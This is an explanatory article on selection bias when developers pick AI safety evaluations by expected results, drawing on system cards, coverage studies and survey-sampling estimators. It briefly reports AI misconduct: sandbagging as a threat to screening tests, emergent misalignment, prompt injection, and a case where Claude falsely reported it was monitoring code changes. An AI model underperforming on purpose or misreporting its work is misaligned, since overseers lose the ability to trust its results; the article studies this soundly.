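# Selection bias when predicted results decide which AI safety evaluations get run

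## How a predicted result comes to decide whether a test is run

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, with a result that the tester can record. Developers use these tests to find out whether a model can break into computer systems, whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon, or how often it goes along with harmful requests. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide on a model's release, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). No developer runs every test it could, and whoever chooses the tests usually has some idea of how each would come out. If those predictions decide which tests are run, the results can give a false picture of the model even if each one is correct. Statisticians call this selection bias, which occurs when the cases people examine differ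 systematically from the cases they draw conclusions about.

Most evaluations consist of many probes, which are single attempts, prompts or scenarios. A benchmark is a standard set of probes that lets testers compare models. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for inputs that make the model fail, often adjusting each attempt based on the last. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one or more components of a system, such as a filter that screens incoming requests, and see what changes. Ablations show which safeguards are effective, but the number of possible ablations grows quickly with the number of components. A system with ten components allows ten single removals and 45 paired ones.

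Evaluations can be expensive to repeat. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, van Deursen and colleagues, 2026) reports that running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex on all 500 software repair tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs $225, compared with $47 for a fifth of them. The full run is a small expense once, but the cost adds up if a developer repeats it after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools. For some models, the same benchmark costs thousands of dollars, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which covers AI agents that look for security vulnerabilities, says full test suites are often too expensive to repeat during ablation studies and recommends using smaller subsets between full runs. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that the volunteers who maintain the repository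 often check their work on a random subset, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data.

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) count money, staff time and intrusiveness as burdens of testing. Some tests are intrusive because they need access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupt its service to users. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

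### Twenty smoke alarms

A landlord has twenty smoke alarms in her building and time to test only five this afternoon. Her candidate set is the full list of tests she could run and wants to say something about, which here means one test for each alarm. Her selection rule is how she uses her expectations to choose the five, whether she has written it down or is following a hunch.

Suppose eight of the alarms are old and twelve are new, and four of the old ones are dead. If she wants a clean certificate, she can test five new alarms and find no fault. To find the dead ones, she would test five old alarms, and most likely two or three would fail. About half of her sample would then be dead, compared with a fifth of all the alarms in the building. In both cases she is using targeted selection, which means choosing tests because of the results she expects.

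Random selection means choosing tests by a draw in which each test's chance of being chosen, called its inclusion probability, is known before the draw. If she draws five alarms from a hat, each alarm in the hat has a one in four chance of being drawn. Over many draws, she would find one dead alarm in five on average, which is the true rate. A single draw can still mislead her, since about 28 draws in 100 would contain no dead alarm. But that error comes from luck, and she can estimate its likely size.

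She could also give some alarms a higher chance of being drawn than others. If she drew four of the eight old alarms and one of the twelve new ones at random, each old alarm would have a one in two chance and each new one a one in twelve chance. She would then test a larger share of the alarms where she expects trouble, and because she knows the chances, she could correct for them when estimating the rate for the whole building. This correction only works if every alarm has some chance of being drawn.

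### Four reasons to let the expected result decide

One reason to run a test is that it will probably produce a pass. The best-known example comes from medicine. Fries and Krishnan (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials*, examined the abstracts of all 45 industry-sponsored drug trials with clinical end-points from a 2001 rheumatology conference, and every trial favoured the sponsor's drug. They attribute this mainly to what they call design bias, in which a company uses its preliminary data to pick the patients, doses and comparison treatments likely to give a good result, and will not pay for a large trial unless it can predict that result with considerable certainty. Fries had often taken part in such planning, but design bias is a hypothesis that they did not measure. They worked from abstracts alone, and 32 of the 45 trials included a placebo group, which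 a drug that has survived years of earlier testing will usually beat. They also partly defend the practice because it weeds out weak drugs early and exposes fewer patients to them.

Red-teamers, by contrast, test where they expect the model to fail. Asgari and colleagues tried an automated version of this on SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model rate the difficulty of every task without seeing how any agent had done, then selected the 20% it rated hardest. Of those tasks, 53.0% exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% in a random sample of the same size. An engineer looking for failures to study and fix would therefore find nearly twice as many in the same number of runs.

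A tester may also want to run the most informative tests. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, doesn't help distinguish between agents, so it makes sense to prefer tasks whose outcome is hard to predict. Asgari and colleagues included a rule that prioritized tasks other agents had solved about half the time. Selecting tasks this way pulls the apparent failure rate towards 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents typically fail about a quarter of the tasks, the selected tasks produced about 40 failures in 100, compared with 27 for a random draw. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fail nearly three quarters, they produced only 64 failures in 122, compared with 89 for a random draw. The rule unintentionally made agents look worse on the first benchmark and better on the second.

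Finally, a tester may skip a test because they expect it to show nothing new. Mougan and colleagues recommend a disciplined form of this to regulators in the European Union. Testers would start with cheap methods, such as multiple-choice questions, and run expensive tests only if the results were worrying or inconclusive, because a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one. In their cybersecurity example, the screening test shows the model which section of code contains a planted flaw. A model that still cannot exploit the flaw is unlikely to find flaws in real software. This reasoning is sound as long as failure on the easy version predicts failure on the hard one. It may not if the model is deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging, which Bengio and colleagues list among the limits of current testing. Skipping the harder test also means there is no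 result to show whether the prediction was wrong.

In practice these motives mix. A developer that feels sure its model will pass a test may run it for reassurance or skip it to save resources, so readers can't tell from a list of completed tests alone why those tests were chosen.

### Choosing what to run and choosing what to publish

Selective publication, the more familiar problem, arises after the results exist. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines it in AI systems that do research autonomously, which can produce many candidate results quickly and keep the most flattering. Pearce, Raman and Turner (2015), in *Randomised trials in context*, cite a case from medicine where both published and unpublished trials were counted. Drug companies had submitted 42 antidepressant trials to the Swedish regulator, half of them positive and half negative. Nineteen of the positive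 trials were published as standalone papers, but only six of the negative ones were. A doctor who read only those 25 papers would have seen a success rate of 76%, while the rate across all 42 trials was 50%.

The usual remedy is to require people to publish everything. Medicine has trial registries for this purpose, and AI has proposals such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* mentions both selective testing and selective disclosure, but a reporting rule mainly affects disclosure. Suppose the landlord posts all five of her results in the hallway. She has hidden nothing, but her tenants still have no results for the other fifteen alarms. If she also posted the list of twenty and her reason for choosing those five, the tenants would know that results are missing and whether they would probably be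 better or worse than the five, but not what they would have been.

Fries and Krishnan distinguish design bias, which operates before a trial begins, from publication bias, which operates after it ends. They also give reasons to think that publication bias could not have produced their 45 out of 45. In one set of cancer trials they cite, 81% of positive trials and 70% of negative trials were published. At those rates, if half of all trials were positive, about 54% of published trials would be positive. Even the much stronger publication bias in the antidepressant case would raise that share to only 76%.

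Pearce and colleagues likewise separate how trials are conducted and reported from which trials take place at all. For example, few trials have tested exercise as a treatment for depression, despite some evidence that it works about as well as drugs. One explanation is that nobody can patent exercise. Even a complete archive of every trial ever run would contain few trials of this treatment. For AI, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a developer's safety report may omit attacks the developer never ran as well as results it finds awkward to disclose. Academic papers on attacks can be biased in the opposite direction, and the survey warns against treating either source as an unbiased census.

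### What a selected result can prove

How much this matters depends on what the tester claims. Some claims are only that something exists, such as that a model can produce working malware or that an alarm does not work. One reproduced failure is enough to support such a claim, however the tester came to look there. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts this in terms of probability. If the question is whether a model is capable of a harmful output at all, the weight of a reproduced example depends only on how often the procedure produces false positives. When the harm is rare, a run without failures barely changes the odds, however long the run.

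Other claims concern a rate, and for these the selection rule matters a great deal. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, then behaves badly on unrelated questions. The 2025 study that introduced the term relied on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that misalignment ran at 20% on those questions and at 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, the model used in the original finding, so the phenomenon is real, but its measured rate depended on which questions were used.

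The experiment by Asgari and colleagues shows the same split within a single benchmark. The selection that found nearly twice as many failures also gave a success rate about 26 percentage points from the true one, compared with about 3 for random samples. Anyone who treated the hardest-looking fifth of the tasks as representative would have concluded that a typical agent fails half of the benchmark, when it fails about a quarter. A rule that ignored expected results and selected different kinds of task was more accurate than random sampling on SWE-bench Verified, with an error of 1.8 points. On a set of programming-contest problems, however, its error was 13.8 points, against 4.2 for random sampling. A tester who has not run the full benchmark cannot know whether the rule will be more accurate than random sampling.

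"Overall risk is low" is also a claim of this second sort, even with no number attached, because it covers tests that nobody ran. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low. A clean result is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails on one in 100 prompts has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, while a model that fails on one in 10,000 has a 95% chance. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. If users send different prompts, a test with no failures does not put an upper limit on the failure rate in use, unless the tester can justify an assumption that links the test results to use.

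When testers look for failures and find none, however, targeting can strengthen the evidence. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-team campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single such campaign that finds no failure provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 prompts answered without failure on a benchmark where an unsafe model fails once in a thousand prompts and an acceptable one half as often. But the testers must know the campaign's success rates, which requires trying it on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports having measured these rates.

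Much therefore depends on how developers choose tests. Do they pick them by the expected result, and could an outsider tell from what they publish? How large an error does a given selection rule cause, and when can it be corrected by calculation? Forecasters whose predictions decide which tests are run may also gain by misreporting what they expect, because a forecast about a test that is never run can't be checked. It is not obvious what payment scheme would keep them honest, or how accurate forecasts of AI test results are to begin with. Tax offices and election officials face a similar choice between checking suspicious cases and drawing some at random. How much have the random checks cost them, what have those checks found, and how much of its testing budget should an AI developer spend on randomly chosen tests when it could spend the same money looking for the worst failure?

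## What developers' documents and coverage studies show

AI companies usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the model and reporting its results on the company's tests. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, Anthropic names some of the tests it left out and explains why. These explanations are direct evidence that an expected result can decide which tests a developer runs.

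### Claude Opus 4.8 and the missing human trials

Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company's *System Card* (2026), published seven weeks earlier, describes as its most capable model. Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview for chemical and biological risks with its full set of methods, including expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model's help improves what people can do. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.8 to be weaker overall, so it ran only automated chemical and biological tests on that model and omitted expert red-teaming, uplift trials and other expensive tests with human participants.

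Five kinds of automated biology test remained. In the first, the model planned how to obtain and build a virus. The other four tested its ability to answer questions about virology images, design DNA that evades the screening used by gene synthesis companies, design RNA sequences, and predict whether altered virus shells would work. Anthropic's table lists 21 scores from these tests. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on 16 of them, the same on three and higher on two. On nine further life-science tests, it did worse on seven, tied on one and did better on one. The prediction that Opus 4.8 would not surpass Mythos Preview was therefore right for most scores, although the 21 scores come from only a few tests and are not 21 independent checks.

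The larger exception was the DNA screening test. Opus 4.8 produced designs that got past the screening for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview did so for none. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's score mainly to its own grading script, which it believes wrongly penalized a reasonable approach. It also says it does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The explanation for the score is plausible, but if the script misgraded Mythos Preview, the test can't show which model is better at evading screening.

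The other exception was the RNA test, in which the model studies a small set of measurements and then predicts how well other sequences will function. Across all the sequences, Opus 4.8's predictions had a correlation of 0.786 with the true values, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.768 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic responded by adding a second measure that covered only the top 5% of sequences, because those are the ones a researcher would go on to make. On this measure Opus 4.8 scored −0.029, no better than guessing, and Mythos Preview scored 0.214.

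Anthropic has a good reason for preferring the second measure, and the preference is supported by the fact that the sequences Opus 4.8 designed also scored lower than those of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic added the measure in response to a result it needed to explain, which makes it weaker evidence than a measure chosen beforehand. Anthropic would also have had less reason to look for a fault if a faulty script had lowered Opus 4.8's score instead, because the result would have matched the prediction.

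Other results in the card show that a model's overall rank doesn't reliably predict its result on a given test. On RNA design, Opus 4.8 did worse than two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In several settings where the model acts on a user's behalf, it was also more vulnerable than its immediate predecessor to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic's safeguards closed that gap in practice, but a prediction that the newer model would be at least as robust without them would have been wrong.

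The tests that Anthropic left out were also the ones most relevant to its conclusion. Mythos Preview had stayed below the threshold for new weapons because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing which hypotheses to pursue. Automated tests provide only indirect evidence about such weaknesses. In the virus shell test, for example, models did worse when they could train on data from a different type of the virus, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they do poorly at strategy in loosely defined scientific work. Testing whether Opus 4.8 would show better judgement alongside a team of biologists would require a trial with people, but Anthropic instead repeated the conclusion it had reached for Mythos Preview.

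The missing trials probably mattered less for known weapons than for new ones. Anthropic already assumes its recent models may significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and it applies strong safeguards by default, so a worse result would have changed little. A surprising result for new weapons could have changed the decision. Anthropic calls its conclusion about them uncertain, though it says early results from tests still in development made it somewhat more confident.

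### Later Claude models

The reasoning behind the Opus 4.8 decision is safest when the stronger model is far below the threshold. If Mythos Preview had been just below it, a weaker model with one unexpected strength might have crossed it. By that standard, the reasoning became riskier during 2026. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, released in June, fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but described this judgement as "much less clear" than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the same threshold "with some uncertainty".

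The contents list of the Opus 5 card includes only automated results under biological risk, as the list for Opus 4.8 does. But Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same underlying model with different safeguards) on many tests and ahead of them on some. A prediction that one model will not surpass another is less reliable when the two perform so similarly.

Sonnet 5 was further behind. Anthropic found it less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research and concluded that it did not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic also rated its alignment risk, the risk from the model's own misbehaviour, as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. A model can therefore be well behind a company's best and still pose more alignment risk than the one it replaces.

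Anthropic does not always skip human trials when it sees little difference between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests. Anthropic evidently still ran a human trial of Opus 5.5, because the card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, includes the results for comparison. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the relevant passages in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used a model for a project on either rare earths or viruses that infect bacteria, and graders assessed their reports. The graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

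No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The trial also revealed persistent errors of judgement, such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overstating the originality of minor variations on existing work. A multiple-choice test would probably miss such errors. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, but he doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. He also asks Anthropic to explain what score would have crossed the threshold.

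### What the rules require

Anthropic's own rules give it a great deal of discretion over which tests to run. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires it to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not require any particular test. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy therefore contains no list of candidate tests that an outsider could use to check whether any are missing.

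The condition also requires developers to judge a model's capability before they do the analysis that it may call for. In practice, they have to rely on cheaper tests or experience with the model. A series of small improvements could fail to trigger the condition. If each of five models is slightly more capable than the last, none may count as significantly more capable than its predecessor, even if the fifth is far more capable than the first, because each published analysis moves the point of comparison.

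Other parts of the policy limit this drift. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly available models, and it promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that they are dangerous. The reports may analyse similar models together if Anthropic justifies the grouping. They also concentrate on a few kinds of harm, which Anthropic describes in the first report, from February 2026, as particularly salient catastrophic risks. If a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must assess whether the report contains enough information to judge the risks. That reviewer could object to a missing trial. An annual check on whether Anthropic followed its own procedures is less likely to catch one, because the procedures do not list the trials.

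The definition of a worrying result can also change. Two days before the date of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, while the new wording covers models that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic presents this as a clarification and believes its earlier decisions would stand under either version. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross. If he is right, the change also affects which tests seem worth running. A trial showing that a model greatly speeds up existing experts' work could have been decisive under the old wording but might not be under the new one.

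The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) ties testing to expected risk more explicitly. Companies that sign its chapter on safety normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but not for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, though companies may disregard minor increases that add no material risk. Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.8 has much the same form, since it also uses lightweight tests to determine whether more demanding ones are run.

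OpenAI and Google DeepMind also build their policies around stages of testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) distinguishes automated tests, which can be repeated often, from "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on early warning tests, with alert levels that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. If the alert level is low enough, an early warning test can somewhat underestimate a model's capabilities and still prompt a closer look in time.

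### The case for skipping tests

Anthropic says on its policy page that risk governance should be "proportional", a principle that Mougan and colleagues also defend. The practical argument for this is that qualified people are scarce. The Mythos 5.2 trial had 16 participants on each of its two projects, and the task was scaled to about 16 hours. If everyone worked for that long, the trial took about 500 hours of participants' time, not counting the time experts spent grading reports. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic published cards for at least nine models or pairs of models. A full set of human trials for each would have occupied many of the specialists the company needs to examine its most capable systems.

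A company with one team of virologists will usually learn more by having them test the model most likely to cross a threshold. If that model cannot do the task even with expert help, a weaker one probably can't either. This is a good reason to test the weaker model less, but not as good a reason to skip it entirely, because the reversals in the Opus 4.8 results show that the ranking is sometimes wrong. If the company occasionally ran a full trial on a model chosen at random from those it would otherwise skip, it would learn how often the ranking is wrong in the tests that matter most.

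Skipping human trials also distorts the overall record. If companies run them mainly on their strongest models, the average result will overstate what a typical model can do. That error is on the cautious side. The more serious problem is that a weaker model that would have done unusually well in a trial would never appear in the record.

### When a test no longer distinguishes between models

Developers also drop tests that every new model passes. Anthropic reports that recent models had surpassed the best human results on many of its automated AI research tests, so it stopped publishing the results and relying on them for decisions about its thresholds. Dropping such tests does little harm if the aim is to compare new models with each other. But beating the best human results is still evidence of what a model can do, and replacement tests may be harder to interpret.

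For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also chose not to repeat its internal staff survey, again because the model ranked below Mythos Preview. Instead, it published five examples of the model falling short of a competent researcher, taken from problems staff had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. In one, a user asked Claude to watch several proposed code changes until they were ready. Claude repeatedly reported that it was watching them when nothing was running, and it broke a rule it had written for itself after an earlier correction.

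Like other examples found by searching for failures, these don't show how often the model fails. But the question here was whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers, so each failure made it look safer rather than more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with serious weaknesses could still greatly accelerate research, and that the examples alone can't rule this out.

Outside testers can choose different tests, but they work within limits that the developer helps to set. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, including a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR said it wanted to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not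 set out to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR received no payment and approved the final text, though Anthropic could review and edit the draft.

As automated tests lose their value, more depends on estimates of the speed of research, which is difficult to measure and has no simple pass mark. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's threshold, which refers to a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity. Mowshowitz still believes that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

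### Surveys and counts

System cards from one company can't show how common these choices are. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) looked more broadly at tests for harms such as bias, privacy violations and environmental damage. It drew on 186 reports that developers published with their models, 183 sources of post-release evaluations, and interviews with developers. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not fill every gap because only developers know some facts, such as where their training data came from.

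In the interviews, developers often gave this work low priority unless it helped people adopt a product or a regulation required it. This suggests a reason for the gaps that has little to do with predicted results, so a missing test doesn't prove that a company expected a bad result or a good one. Neither the count of reports nor a comparison of system cards against a reporting standard such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* can distinguish a test that nobody ran from one that a developer ran and kept private.

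*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified some private tests on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site's policies allowed some companies to try many versions and publish only the scores they wanted. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but choosing the best score inflates it even if every score is measured fairly. If 27 variants were equally good and chance typically moved each score by about 10 points, the best of them would be expected to score about 20 points above its true level.

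Meta's other 26 scores exist and could in principle become public, but Anthropic never ran the human trials on Opus 4.8, so there are no results to release.

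## The mathematics of the bias and of its correction

Testers who know how likely each test was to be run can calculate how far the selection shifts the average, and they can often correct for it, although the results of the skipped tests are unknown. Survey statisticians developed most of this mathematics to account for people who don't answer questionnaires, and it applies to AI tests with little change.

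Suppose a developer has 100 probes, and its model would fail ten of them, a failure rate of 10%. A forecaster predicts a failure rate of 30% for 20 of the probes, which is right, since six of them would fail. The forecaster predicts 2% for the other 80, which is too low, since four of them (5%) would fail. The developer wants to know the overall failure rate but can see only the forecasts, not the results. It will see a rate of 5% if it runs only the 80 low-risk probes, and 30% if it runs only the 20 high-risk ones.

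### Where the error comes from

Let y be a probe's result, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and let π be its inclusion probability. Over many draws, a probe with twice the inclusion probability turns up twice as often. The average result among the probes that the developer runs therefore tends to

mean(π × y) / mean(π)

The covariance of π and y, written Cov(π, y), is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Replacing the mean of the product in the expression above gives

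average over tests run → true average + Cov(π, y) / mean(π)

The last term is the bias. It is positive if probes that would fail are more likely than others to enter the sample, and negative if they are less likely.

Now suppose the developer runs all 20 high-risk probes and a random eight of the other 80. The inclusion probabilities are 1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.28. The mean of π × y is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.1) / 100, or 0.064, so the covariance is 0.064 − 0.28 × 0.10 = 0.036. Dividing by 0.28 gives a bias of 12.9 percentage points, so the raw failure rate averages 22.9%. The 28 probes contain 6.4 failures on average, which gives the same rate.

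If the covariance is zero, there is no bias. A developer that leaves out its slowest probes to save money does not bias the average, provided that slow probes fail as often as fast ones. Choosing probes by their predicted results distorts the average because the predictions are partly accurate. If the forecaster had no skill, the selection would be much like a random one and would cause no systematic error.

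Flores Cervantes (2016), in *A More Unified Statistical Approach to Nonresponse and Weighting Adjustments*, gives a version of the formula that uses the correlation between inclusion and result. In this version, the bias also grows with the spread of the inclusion probabilities relative to their mean. The bias can therefore be large even when the correlation is weak, if some tests are almost certain to run and others are almost certain not to.

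The number of tests run is a poor guide to the size of the bias. The developer that ran 80 of its 100 probes got half the true rate, while a random sample of ten would have given the correct rate on average. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and the bias in its results.

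Large candidate sets make matters worse. For a single completed sample, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) gives an exact formula for the error, in which n is the number of cases observed out of N:

error = correlation between being observed and the result × √((N − n) / n) × standard deviation of the results

Suppose a developer runs 200 probes from a set of 10,000 in which 10% would fail. The square root of the ratio of unrun to run probes is 7, and the standard deviation of the pass/fail outcomes is 0.3. A correlation of only 0.05 between being run and failing therefore produces an error of 10.5 percentage points (0.05 × 7 × 0.3), which raises the apparent failure rate from 10% to 20.5%. A random sample of 200 would typically be off by about two points.

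### Weighting the results

The usual correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each observed result by one divided by its inclusion probability. Horvitz and Thompson published the standard estimator in 1952:

estimate = (1/N) × sum, over the tests run, of y / π

Each of the eight randomly chosen low-risk probes had a one in ten chance of running, so it counts as ten probes in the estimate, while each high-risk probe counts as one. If k of the eight fail, the estimated failure rate is (6 + 10k)%.

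The estimate averages 10% over many draws, but no single draw gives 10%. About 65% of the time, none of the eight fails and the estimate is 6%. About 30% of the time, one fails and the estimate is 16%. In the remaining 5%, it is 26% or more. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically is from 10%, is 5.9 percentage points.

When all eight pass, the developer can also underestimate its uncertainty. The usual formula estimates the standard error from the variation among the sampled results, and eight passes have no variation, so the estimate would be 6% with a standard error of zero. A direct calculation is safer. If 24 or more of the 80 probes would fail, the chance that eight random ones all pass is less than 5%. The developer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the overall rate is no higher than 29%.

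The table compares five ways of choosing probes, with averages over many draws.

| Probes run | Raw failure rate | Weighted estimate | Standard error | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 low-risk | 5% | No valid weights | – | 4 |
| All 20 high-risk | 30% | No valid weights | – | 6 |
| All 20 high-risk and a random 8 of the 80 | 22.9% | 10% | 5.9 points | 6.4 |
| A random 10 of the 20 and a random 18 of the 80 | 13.9% | 10% | 4.2 points | 3.9 |
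| A random 28 of all 100 | 10% | 10% | 4.8 points | 2.8 |

The last three rows all use 28 runs. Running every high-risk probe finds more than twice as many failures as a plain random draw, but it measures the overall failure rate less accurately. The most accurate of the three methods gives more runs to groups that are large or whose results vary a lot. This is a form of importance sampling, which means drawing more heavily where doing so reduces error. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses importance sampling to evaluate models with fewer labelled examples.

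Very small inclusion probabilities make the estimate erratic. If the developer ran only one of the 80 low-risk probes, its result would count for all 80. The estimate would be 6% if the probe passed and 86% if it failed. The estimates would still average 10% over many draws, but neither would be much use in deciding whether to release a model.

How the tests are drawn also affects the error. The simplest method flips a weighted coin for each test, so the number of tests varies. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, point out that this fits badly with a fixed budget and adds error. They recommend a method that in effect repeats the coin flips until the sample is the right size, with the coins adjusted to keep the intended inclusion probabilities. If the developer flipped a one-in-ten coin for each low-risk probe and estimated the pass rate instead of the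 failure rate, the standard error would be 26 points, mostly because the number of probes would vary. With exactly eight probes, it would be 5.9 points.

### Adding the forecasts back in

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses forecasts, if at all, only to set the inclusion probabilities. The difference estimator also uses them as a first guess at every result. It starts with the average forecast, then corrects it with the weighted forecast errors from the tests that were run. If f is a probe's forecast, then

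estimate = mean(f) + (1/N) × sum, over the tests run, of (y − f) / π

Machine-learning researchers often call this approach prediction-powered inference. In the example, the average forecast is 7.6% and the correction adds 2.4 points on average, so the corrected estimate averages 10%, the true value.

In this case the forecasts don't improve accuracy. Every probe in a group has the same forecast, and the design already fixes how many probes come from each group, so the two estimators give the same result in every draw. Forecasts can help only if they distinguish between probes within a group. Suppose a better forecaster gave ten of the 80 low-risk probes a 40% chance of failure and the other 70 no chance, and all four failures were among the ten. The standard error would fall from 5.9 points to 4.7. If a bad forecaster instead gave a 50% chance to 40 probes that would all pass, and no chance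 to the 40 that included the failures, the standard error would rise to 9.9 points.

Even with the bad forecasts, the estimate would average 10%. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) gives the short proof. A test enters the sample with probability π and counts 1/π times when it does, so it counts π × 1/π = 1 time on average. The forecasts for the whole set then cancel out and leave the true average. Forecasters with an incentive to mislead can therefore make the estimate noisier but can't bias it.

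This guarantee requires forecasts that don't depend on which tests the draw selects. A program that learns from the sampled results and then supplies forecasts for the same estimate violates this requirement. Dagdoug and Haziza recommend cross-fitting, in which the program learns from one part of the data and makes predictions for another. Surveys rarely have a fixed model from outside the sample, according to *Variance estimation for ensemble-based model-assisted survey estimators using U- and V-statistics* (2025). An AI developer can avoid the problem by writing down its forecasts before the draw.

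### Tests with no chance of running

Both estimators require the selection rule to have full support, meaning that every inclusion probability is above zero. A test with no chance of running never enters the sum, so no weight can correct for its absence. Dagdoug and Haziza describe two common ways that surveys violate this requirement. In cut-off sampling, surveyors deliberately exclude everything above or below some threshold, much as a developer does when it runs only tests with a high predicted risk. In undercoverage, some cases are missing from the list that the sample is drawn from, such as households without internet access in a web survey. An attack that nobody has thought of is likewise missing from a developer's candidate set, and randomizing the draw won't add it.

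If the developer runs only the 20 high-risk probes, its estimate of the overall failure rate depends on the formula it uses. The raw average is 30%, which assumes that the other 80 probes fail just as often. The difference estimator gives 7.6%, which assumes that the 2% forecast for those 80 is right. Dividing the six failures by 100, as the Horvitz–Thompson formula would, gives 6%, which assumes that the other 80 all pass. The developer has no results from those 80 probes, so it can't tell which assumption is closest.

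Without any assumption about the missing results, an evaluator can only work out the best and worst cases. If all 80 missing probes would pass, the failure rate is 6%, and if all would fail, it is 86%. The gap between these bounds equals the share of probes that didn't run. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in lending. An analyst can check an AI system's judgement of applicants who received loans, but not of those whom the loan officers rejected and the AI would have accepted. The width of the bounds on the AI's performance is proportional to the size of that group.

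If the developer can defend the assumption that low-risk probes fail no more often than high-risk ones, the upper bound falls from 86% to 30%. But running eight random probes lowers it to 29%, at 95% confidence, if they all pass, and this requires no trust in the forecaster.

Estimating the standard error without bias also requires that any two tests have some chance of both being run. If a developer starts at a random point on a list and tests every tenth probe, each probe has a one-in-ten chance of being tested, but neighbouring probes are never both tested. The landlord who drew only one of her twelve new smoke alarms had the same problem. She could estimate the number of dead alarms without bias, but with only one result from the new alarms, she couldn't tell how much they varied.

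### Recorded forecasts and private knowledge

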